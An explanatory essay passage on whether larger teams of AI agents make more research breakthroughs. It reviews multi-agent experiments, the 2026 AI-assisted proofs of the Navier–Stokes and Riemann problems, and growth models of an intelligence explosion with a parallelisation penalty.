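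This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. Nobody has shown that the quality of research ideas follows a bell curve, and in real groups the correlation between members varies from pair to pair.

The comparison with 23 attempts also holds only for the average. Suppose a breakthrough requires an attempt at least 4 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of at least one is about 27 percent with 10,000 independent attempts, 0.9 percent with 10,000 attempts at a correlation of 0.75, and 0.07 percent with 23 independent attempts. Similarity still removes most of the benefit, but the 10,000 similar attempts are about twelve times as likely to succeed as the 23 independent ones, because the part they share is occasionally very good, which raises all of them at once. A large group of similar researchers may therefore be more likely to make a rare breakthrough than the averages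 suggest.

The calculation also leaves out what people learn from one another. In Lazer and Friedman's model, copying makes attempts more similar, but it also gives everyone a better starting point. Specialists who share the burden of knowledge can together produce a solution that no number of separate attempts would find. Communication is therefore more likely to help when a problem requires combining several pieces of knowledge than when it requires many different guesses.

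An author count doesn't distinguish between the number of attempts a group makes, how similar those attempts are, and how much the members communicate. A paper with ten authors may come from ten people who developed one idea, or from ten who each tried something different and published what worked. Ten people who work separately on the same problem may appear in the data as ten solo authors, or as only one if the other nine fail and publish nothing. To separate the effects of these three factors, an experimenter would have to vary them one at a time. This is hard with scientists but easier with AI agents, because the experimenter controls their number and messages. However, agents that run on the same model may produce similar attempts even if they never communicate.

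## What do experiments with teams of AI agents show?

A pattern found in human teams will hold for AI agents only if its causes do.

Several of those causes are weak or absent in agents. An agent has no career to protect and gets no credit for adding its name to a safe paper, although the people who pay for it may still prefer predictable results. Agents also need specialists less, because a single model has learned from text in almost every field. Meetings take less time too, since an agent can read a colleague's report in seconds. But a short message leaves out part of what the sender found, and reading it uses computing that could have gone into the problem. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call these losses a "coordination tax".

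Shared errors may be a bigger problem for teams of agents than for teams of people. Scientists on a team have usually had different teachers and read different papers, whereas agents are often copies of one model. If that model has wrongly learned that a promising method doesn't work, every agent starts with the same mistake.

### How similar are the agents' ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored how similar the lists were. Unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical ones score 1. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages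 between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that unrelated answers are the wrong comparison, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if they make different points. When the researchers scored pairs of this kind for similarity, 20 to 32 percent were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but much of the original result comes from answering the same question. The original study also can't show that models repeat one another more than people do, because nobody collected human answers to the same requests.

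In one test that doesn't depend on the similarity score, the critics asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river, so a team that mixed all 15 models would still have produced mostly river metaphors. The answers also contained 36 rarer comparisons, and the critics found that changing the instructions made models' answers more varied.

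Language models also repeat research ideas. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites an experiment in which models generated 4,000 ideas and only about 200, or 5 percent, were not duplicates.

Giving agents different identities doesn't always make them judge ideas differently. In *Dynamic Knowledge Exchange and Dual-diversity Review*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2025) had agents with the backgrounds of different scientists choose between research ideas. In one case, two agents that had read the same eight papers chose the same idea and explained the choice in the same words. With only two papers each, they chose differently. Yu and colleagues therefore divided the literature among the agents, so that each judged the ideas from different evidence.

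Similarity reduces the value of extra attempts, as in the earlier calculation with correlated draws. But that calculation uses the correlation in quality between attempts, which none of these studies measured. They measured how alike the answers are, and two similar proposals can differ greatly in quality if only one contains a fatal mistake.

### Do larger teams have better ideas?

In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked teams of 2 to 8 agents to propose research on language processing. All the agents in the main experiment ran on DeepSeek-V3, but each received the background of a real scientist. Each team started from a published paper, searched the literature, and revised its ideas over three rounds. A language model then compared the ideas in pairs, and those with the most wins counted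 as good.

In the third round, about 20 percent of the ideas from teams of two or three were good, compared with about 25 percent for teams of four to seven and 20 percent for teams of eight. The share of ideas unlike any of the ten most relevant papers (novelty) showed no clear trend. The share of ideas without a near-duplicate among the others (uniqueness) fell as teams grew.

Larger teams would have a smaller share of unique ideas even if their ideas were just as varied, because they produced more ideas. Teams of two averaged 75 ideas a round, and teams of eight averaged 126. Suppose that any two ideas have a 0.2 percent chance of being near-duplicates. A given idea would then have an 86 percent chance of being unique among 75 ideas (0.998⁷⁴), and a 78 percent chance among 126 (0.998¹²⁵).

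The peak at four to seven agents is weak evidence too. Chen and Zhang used only five starting papers for each team size, and they matched the number of agents to the number of authors on the paper. Teams of eight therefore worked from different papers than teams of four, which could easily explain a gap of 5 percentage points. The 2019 study of human teams found that disruption falls with each added author, so it doesn't support a peak at a medium size, although Chen and Zhang see the two results as consistent.

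A single agent with the same search tools did better than the teams on novelty and uniqueness, but the teams' ideas won more comparisons. Discussion may improve ideas by narrowing them. Chen and Zhang traced one idea through the three rounds and found that the share of its concepts that came from the previous version rose from 12 to 78 percent.

Other experiments found different best sizes, or none. VirSci, an earlier system that also gives agents the backgrounds of real scientists, did best with four and eight agents, according to Yu and colleagues. Their own successor to VirSci improved little when they doubled the team from four to eight. Both systems rely on an unusual novelty score:

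novelty = (distance from older papers × citations of similar recent papers) / distance from recent papers

"Recent" here means after 2011. The agents work from older papers, so a proposal that resembles a successful later paper is meant to show foresight. The score may partly reflect memory, because the language models learned from text written long after 2011. With the largest model tested, the successor's ideas were closer to older papers than VirSci's were (0.40 against 0.44) but scored higher for novelty (4.60 against 3.70), mainly because the recent papers they resembled had more citations.

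Chen, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Brainstorming*, had DeepSeek-V3 agents write research proposals on 20 topics in AI, and two other language models rated them out of 10. After eight rounds of discussion, teams of three, four and five agents scored almost the same (8.09, 8.10 and 8.09), but going from one agent to three added about 0.45 points. In a blind comparison of 40 pairs of proposals, people preferred the team's version 87.5 percent of the time. Part of this gain may come from extra computing, since three agents in discussion produce more text than one agent revising its own work.

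The roles that Chen and colleagues assigned had larger effects than team size. According to one of the two judges, teams from several disciplines scored 8.52 and teams of mixed seniority 8.48, while teams of only junior researchers scored 7.73, about the same as a single agent (7.75). They conclude that teams need expertise. But all the agents ran on the same model, so the "junior" ones knew as much as the others, and an agent told to act like a beginner may just write like one. Chen and colleagues also attribute a gain of 0.57 points to having a leader, but that gain is over a single agent. Teams without a leader gained 0.46 over a single agent, so the leader added only about 0.11 points, or 0.02 according to the other judge.

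Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on team size in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, because they used human judges and also gave the same tasks to people. Teams of three or six worked on problems such as plastic waste and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Five people rated each solution for novelty and usefulness without knowing who had produced it, and the creativity score was novelty multiplied by usefulness.

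Doubling team size from three to six didn't raise average creativity for people or AI agents. GPT-4.1, the only model tested at both sizes, scored 0.280 with three agents and 0.271 with six, while people scored 0.155 and 0.142. Neither difference was statistically significant. The larger AI teams had ideas that were more novel but less useful, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

AI teams scored 0.297 overall, far above the human teams' 0.151. Single agents also scored far above human teams, averaging between 0.253 and 0.306 depending on the model. The best team design for each model scored between 0.298 and 0.345, but picking the best of several designs exaggerates the advantage of teams. GPT-4.1 teams that didn't discuss their ideas scored 0.212, below a single GPT-4.1 agent. The human teams had 12 minutes per problem, and more than half of their members were students, so the results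 don't show how agents compare with experienced researchers.

Hu and colleagues also gave some GPT-4.1 agents different personalities, taken from the human participants. This did not make teams more creative, and teams without assigned personalities had the most novel ideas. Chen and colleagues, however, had found that varied roles help a lot. The two studies used different tasks and different judges, and either could explain the conflicting results. A language model acting as judge may rate a proposal higher for mentioning several disciplines, whether or not the idea is better.

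### When does adding agents help?

A larger team usually uses more computing, so a fair test has to give a single agent as much as the whole team. Kim and colleagues did this by limiting the total number of working rounds and dividing them among a team's members. They tested nine models on six kinds of task, using a single agent and four kinds of team with up to four agents each. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams discussed the task as equals, and hybrid teams combined the two approaches.

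The table gives the single agent's success rate and how much higher or lower the best and worst kinds of team scored, as a percentage of that rate.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
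| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Making items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than a single agent, but results ranged from large gains to large losses. Teams did best when they could divide the task. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings, and a coordinator can combine their findings. But making an item in Minecraft, a building video game, takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in place, and crafts the wall. Centralised teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. They used much of their budget on messages.

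Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time, because there is less left to improve. This threshold is rough, since decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63 percent of the time, and centralised teams did much worse on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34 percent of the time. But if the threshold is approximately right, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve.

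Independent teams did worst overall, succeeding 37 percent of the time compared with 46.6 percent for a single agent. This is weak evidence against separate attempts, because each agent had only part of the budget and the program that joined their answers didn't compare them or take a vote. In a search for a proof, by contrast, someone would check every attempt and keep any that worked.

Kim and colleagues estimate that teams also needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, to match a single agent's performance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when teams built web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

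### Keeping agents partly separate

In the recipe model, people who copied the best solution too quickly stopped exploring. One remedy is to let groups work separately and share their results only occasionally. FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2023, does this with computer programs, which it keeps in separate groups called islands. A language model reads a few of the best programs from a single island and writes a new one, which an automatic test scores. Every few hours, the system clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a good program from one of the remaining islands.

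FunSearch improved on a known result in the cap set problem, where the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, it found 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines islands with a method that keeps good programs of different kinds even if they don't score highest. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released later that year, also uses islands and occasionally moves programs between them.

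These results came from complete systems, so they don't show how much the islands contributed. If the same model writes the programs for every island, the islands can follow different paths, but none can use a method that the model never generates.

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) assigns agents different things to look for. A "gap finder" reads earlier work on a problem and identifies a weakness that the existing solutions share. An "innovator" then searches other fields for a way around a similar difficulty. For example, web search engines save time by making a quick shortlist of pages before ranking them carefully, and the same method works for recommending products. A third agent writes the proposal.

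Liu and colleagues tested IdeaScientist on problems from 277 papers published in 2026 and blocked it from searching literature from that year. It scored 14 percent higher than the best open-source research system and 5.9 percent higher than the commercial agent Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8. However, IdeaScientist runs on the same model that judged the proposals, and language models can favour their own work.

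The training also discourages breakthroughs, because two-thirds of the main reward depended on how closely an agent's work matched the content and references of the paper that human researchers wrote. This rewards agents for predicting what researchers will do next, so a better idea that nobody was about to have would earn less.

Asaria and colleagues go further and divide agents into separate laboratories. Agents acting as lead researchers write proposals to compete for computing resources. "Mavericks" propose risky work, "followers" extend promising results, and "skeptics" try to refute what others have found. The laboratories share results only at occasional conferences, so they have time to try different approaches before everyone knows which is ahead.

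The system has involved about 10,000 agents, but Asaria and colleagues haven't yet compared it with an unorganised group that has the same computing budget. They cite a smaller experiment in which 16 agents with lead researchers, review panels and reputations produced more novel and better findings than independent agents on the same budget. When asked to improve the early training of language models, the laboratories in their own system converged on one approach, building large models out of smaller trained ones. The agent that judged boldness scored proposals about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the agents that judged method and value, either because few of the proposals were bold or because it was too harsh.

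### Is one agent one mind?

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) questions whether a single agent has only one point of view, as comparisons between one agent and a team assume. James Evans, who led the 2019 study of human teams, had recently worked on a study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Such models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and these often read like several people debating, asking questions, checking claims and settling disagreements. Evans and colleagues call this a "society of thought".

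They report that these imitated debates help explain why reasoning models do better on hard problems. They tested this by encouraging the debates. The debates became more common when training rewarded only correct answers, even though nobody trained the models to argue with themselves.

An experiment that finds no benefit from a second agent may therefore be comparing two agents with one that has already debated the problem internally. Hu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Changing how a team discussed its ideas moved the average creativity score by up to 0.096 for GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model. For the reasoning model o3, it moved the score by up to 0.038 at low effort and 0.023 at high effort. But o3 at high effort also scored higher than GPT-4.1 with every kind of discussion, so it may have had less room to improve.

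A team can also have fewer points of view than agents, since copies of one model may reason alike. An internal debate has a similar limit, because one model produces every voice and they may all share its blind spots. Experiments would be easier to compare if researchers also reported how much computing each team used and how often its members made the same mistakes.

### Do these tests measure discovery?

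The experiments comparing ideas from larger and smaller teams used at most eight agents, and most of their models date from 2024 or 2025. Current models are much more capable, so the best team size may have changed, especially if stronger reasoning reduces the need for discussion.

Most of the experiments on research ideas also used language models as judges. Kong, Sun and colleagues (*AI for Auto-Research*, 2026) reviewed research on AI scientists up to June 2026 and concluded that language models can't reliably judge novelty. They also found that AI-generated ideas often turn out worse once someone carries them out. A high rating for a proposal is therefore weak evidence that the research would succeed.

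None of the experiments measured breakthroughs. They mostly compared average ratings, but a breakthrough depends on the rare best result. A team size that lowers the average could still produce more exceptional ideas. The disruption index can't be calculated for new proposals because they have no citations. Famous open problems in mathematics are a better test, since experts agreed on their importance long before anyone solved them, and a proof can be checked.

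## How many agents produced the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026?

AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026. One of the proofs came from a group of about 10,000 agents, but for most of the others nobody has disclosed how many agents ran. OpenAI gave the fullest account, which covers its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

### OpenAI's groups of agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call a singularity or a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

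According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. On 1 September, the company began trying a new internal model, in training since 28 August, on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Staff divided the agents into groups. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

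Different groups of agents received different versions of the problem. In two of the four official versions, the task is to prove that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, and in the other two it is to prove that a fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force. Two mathematicians showed in November that a fluid can blow up even without a force, so at least some of the agents looking for a proof of smoothness were trying to prove something false. Because the versions were divided among separate groups, this did not take up the whole effort.

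OpenAI also set its agents some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. Partway through, they switched the agents to a newer version of the model. Eighty-eight hours after the first agents had started, a group of about 10,000 agents, guided by the collected ideas, found a proof that a fluid can blow up under a smooth force. The Euler work took about 50 of those hours, so the agents had the Euler proof for at most about 38.

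OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model then spent 17 hours putting the result into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. Unless the messages were very long, nearly all of these tokens went into the agents' own work rather than messages. A group of 10,000 agents contains almost 50 million pairs, so if each message went to a single agent, at least about 95 percent of the pairs never exchanged one. OpenAI doesn't say whether agents could write to many others at once.

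In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million at that price.

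### The human work behind the proof

Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a strategy from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa began building blow-ups by hand, one layer at a time. Most researchers in the field were instead using computers to simulate a promising flow and then proving that the errors were small enough not to matter.

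Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the idea with a general equation, N(u) = f. Here u is the fluid's motion, f is the outside force, and N is the rule that gives the force needed for a particular motion. One starts with a smooth motion u₁ and adds a small, rapidly varying correction u₂, chosen so that

N(u₁ + u₂) − N(u₁) ≈ 0

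The correction makes the motion more extreme but needs almost no extra force. One then adds a third layer that varies even faster, and so on without end.

Suppose each layer adds twice as much speed as the one before and needs a quarter as much extra force. The total speed, 1 + 2 + 4 + …, grows without limit, while the total force, 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, is only 4/3. But the total force may not be smooth. If each layer also varies ten times as fast as the one before, the slopes of the extra forces grow by a factor of 10/4 = 2.5 each time, so the total force becomes infinitely steep. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved by 2023 that a version of the Euler equations can blow up, but their proof used a force that wasn't smooth.

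Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a variant of the method that keeps the force smooth for the Euler equations. They used several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster said progress was slow for most of a year, but by 22 August they had a proof checked in Lean. They announced it about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its result.

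Buckmaster's statement raised the possibility that OpenAI had benefited from unpublished work that he and Alpöge had entered into its products. OpenAI recognises their priority on the forced Euler problem. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before the pair released it, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

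OpenAI also says that its proofs differ significantly from theirs, but the European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that the Navier–Stokes proof uses a strategy closely related to one from Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster made heavy use of AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without any outside force, as Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that this result is stronger than OpenAI's. A force of zero is perfectly smooth, so a proof without a force also answers the question about smooth forces, but a proof with a smooth force doesn't show that the equations can blow up without one. Alpöge and Buckmaster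 used a computer to find an approximate blow-up that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact one exists nearby. Their method is closer to the approach most researchers had been following than to the layered construction.

### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to any given size can differ from a known estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

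Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who supplied which idea. Alpöge had been trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the full problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He says Claude made tens of remarkable suggestions and describes one.

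The suggestion concerns a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for a related problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. It relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, where a repeated zero counts once for each repetition. For example, (x − 3)² has a double zero at 3. If a polynomial of degree d has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then

N × m ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m

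A polynomial of degree 1,000 can therefore have zeros repeated ten times at no more than 100 points. This limit falls as the zeros repeat more often.

Repeated zeros of a polynomial are easy to work with because one can find them by differentiating. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude's proof uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates the effect of repetition. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the numbers up to a million.

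Alpöge's timeline of the work covers 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with an OpenAI result called the Stepanov determinant, so part of the opening idea probably came from outside his work with Claude.

Neither Tao's summary nor the passages Mowshowitz quotes from Alpöge give the number of agents or the amount of computing used. Calling this the work of one person and one agent would be a guess, because "Claude" is the name of a model, and Alpöge could have been running one copy of it or thousands.

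The table compares four of the results.

| | Euler without a force | Navier–Stokes with a force | Euler with a force | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | OpenAI staff | OpenAI staff | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Alpöge |
| Agents | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 in the final group | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Time | About 50 hours | 88 hours, including the Euler work | About a year | 41 days |
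| Compute | Not disclosed separately | 130 billion output tokens | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who chose the problem | OpenAI staff | OpenAI staff | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Alpöge |
| Who supplied the opening idea | The agents, by OpenAI's account | The Euler agents, and Córdoba and his colleagues | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Alpöge, building on earlier results |

### Did a small group open the way for a large one?

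OpenAI used about 100 agents to solve the Euler problem and then 10,000 to produce a proof about Navier–Stokes. These results may look like a repeat of the 2019 finding, with the smaller group finding an opening and the larger group developing it.

But the two stages differed in more than the number of agents. The Navier–Stokes agents worked on a different problem and had a finished Euler proof to learn from. They also had more computing power, a newer version of the model, and ideas that staff had collected from other groups. Any of these could explain why they succeeded. OpenAI doesn't report trying only 100 agents with the Euler proof and the newer model, so we can't tell whether the other 9,900 made a difference.

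Unreported failures make the comparison harder still. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to only one, but it didn't say how many groups of each size had worked on them. If 40 groups of about 100 agents each tried a problem and only the Euler group succeeded, the success rate for groups of that size would be 2.5 percent. If only two such groups tried, it would be 50 percent.

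Anthropic revealed more about its failures in an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, in August. According to the paper, which lists Claude (2026) as its author, Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. The attempt produced a new partial result but didn't prove the hypothesis. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) contains the transcript of one agent, E2, which worked on an idea from a coordinating agent. E2 found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested. It reached the result in about three and a half hours.

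Besides the route in that transcript, Anthropic lists more than a dozen others that agents explored, most of which failed. Someone who read only the transcript might conclude that a single agent made the discovery, but the result could equally count as one success among many attempts. In that case, it is not evidence that agents do better in small groups.

Two other cases don't fit the pattern of small groups opening new lines of work and large groups developing them. Ten weeks after OpenAI's 10,000 agents produced a Navier–Stokes result, two people with AI tools produced a stronger one. Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis started from a result that a large company had published. If we count only people, these look like small teams building on the work of large ones. But Alpöge used an internal AI model for the Riemann proof, and nobody has disclosed how many agents either project ran,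 so these cases can't show that small groups of agents are good at developing ideas.

Alpöge's skill may also have mattered more than the number of agents. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine reporter Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage suspects that Alpöge's success came from both skill in using AI and access to better models and more computing, but doesn't know how much each contributed.

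Some old problems have needed far less effort. In July, OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. The conjecture is about covering every link in a network exactly twice with closed loops. The prompt called for at least eight hours of work, but the model produced a proof after one. So a large group of agents isn't always necessary, although a problem's age is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI.

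OpenAI's results are better evidence about how to organise agents than about how many to use. Its groups of agents worked separately and later shared their best ideas, much like the islands in FunSearch. This arrangement can work on a very hard problem, but we can't tell whether it works better than letting all the agents communicate from the start, because OpenAI didn't report a comparison.

### Is proving a famous conjecture disruptive?

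These proofs are breakthroughs, but whether they are disruptive depends on how later papers cite them. Many results in number theory assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Papers that rely on the hypothesis can now cite the proof without citing the work it built on, which would make the proof look disruptive. It would look developmental if cited together with its sources, as it will be in papers about how the proof works.

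Suppose that 100 later papers cite the proof and another 100 cite only its sources. If 70 of the first 100 cite only the proof and 30 also cite its sources, D is (70 − 30)/200 = 0.20. If 30 cite only the proof and 70 also cite its sources, D for the same proof is −0.20.

The Riemann proof looks developmental, judging by the earlier work it uses. Alpöge calls it a descendant of Stepanov's argument, and on a first look Tao thought that it drew on the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory and geometry. But it has already displaced at least one result. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, wondered how big a step this was towards the full hypothesis. Less than seven weeks later,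 Alpöge's proof made the weaker result redundant.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also looks developmental, because it follows an existing strategy. On 3 September, a few days before the announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, so much of the problem's value lay in what mathematicians would learn by solving it. If they learned little from the proof and moved on, they might cite neither the proof nor the work behind it, and D would barely reflect the loss.

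Citations can't settle any of this yet, because the proofs are at most a few months old and even a five-year window can be too short to detect displacement. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

The Riemann proof also has no ordinary list of references. According to Torres, Alpöge released only the Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. If a database recorded no references for the proof, its D would be 1, the maximum, as soon as anyone cited it. If we treated the proof like the software in the 2019 study and counted the code it uses, its only direct reference would be Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, so later authors may cite a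 shorter version by someone else.

Author counts don't show how many agents took part either. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI still signs its mathematical papers with only the company's name, and that Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

Many mathematicians object to measuring success by the number of problems solved. In September Tao wrote that solving a problem like Navier–Stokes is only a proxy for the main goal of developing understanding. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of checking results, giving credit and passing on understanding. If understanding is the goal, the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the results announced on 20 November, has so far achieved the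 least. Tao ranked three of those results by how well people had digested them, putting a readable proof of the unforced Euler blow-up by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu first and the Riemann hypothesis last.

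## Will more AI researchers bring sudden jumps in progress?

OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem without having to recruit anyone, because a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers can handle. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, while the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. The paper argues that AI could therefore bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Whether that happens depends partly on how much each extra researcher adds to progress.

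### How much do extra researchers add?

Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate one another's work and all of them have to coordinate. Forecasters call this shortfall the parallelisation penalty. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls it the stepping-on-toes effect and takes it from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its simplest form,

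research input = s × N^λ

where s is how fast each researcher works, N is how many work at the same time, and λ (lambda) is a number no greater than 1 that sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 1, there is no penalty. The lower it is, the less each extra researcher adds.

| λ | Research input with 100 times as many researchers | Research input with researchers 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 10 times |
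| 0.7 | 25 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 10 times |

Speed carries no penalty because someone who works ten times as fast can use the result of each step to plan the next one, while ten people working in parallel can't use results that nobody has yet. If λ is 0.5, a tenfold gain in speed is worth as much as having 100 times as many copies. If λ is 0.2, it is worth as much as having 100,000 times as many.

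Forecasters mostly choose a value for λ instead of measuring it. The AI forecaster Tom Davidson, for example, used 0.7 as the default in a 2023 model. Economic data on human research can't easily supply a better number, because ideas may also get harder to find as technology advances. Jones's model includes both effects:

percentage growth of technology = δ × N^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, δ is the productivity of each researcher, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers quadruples while technology doubles, and technology keeps growing by the same percentage each year, then 4^λ must equal 2^β, so β is twice λ. A severe penalty combined with a slow rise in difficulty (λ = 0.2, β = 0.4) therefore fits these figures as well as a mild penalty combined with a fast rise (λ = 0.7, β = 1.4).

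A value of λ for human scientists might not apply to agents. Copies of one model probably duplicate more of one another's work than scientists do, which would lower λ, but they also read one another's reports much faster, which would raise it. The right value may also depend on the task. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, splitting a fixed budget between several agents greatly improved performance in financial analysis but worsened it in Minecraft.

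The penalty also affects whether AI research can keep speeding itself up. Ord describes models in which AI does all the research and A is how efficiently that AI uses computing power. With a fixed number of computers, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers. The speed of progress then depends on A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. If this exponent is above 1, growth keeps accelerating, and in the equation A becomes infinite at a finite date.

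If β is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.7, so progress is slower than exponential. But if the company uses its efficiency gains to run each agent faster instead of running more agents, the penalty disappears and the exponent becomes 1 + 1 − 0.8 = 1.2. The same improvements would then lead to explosive growth. However, companies can trade copies for speed only up to a point, because a language model writes text one piece at a time.

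### What slows the feedback loop?

Faster researchers gain little if they spend their time waiting for experiments. To find out whether a new training method works, AI researchers usually have to train models with it, and a company has a limited number of computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) analyses this constraint using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computers, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however much labour is added.

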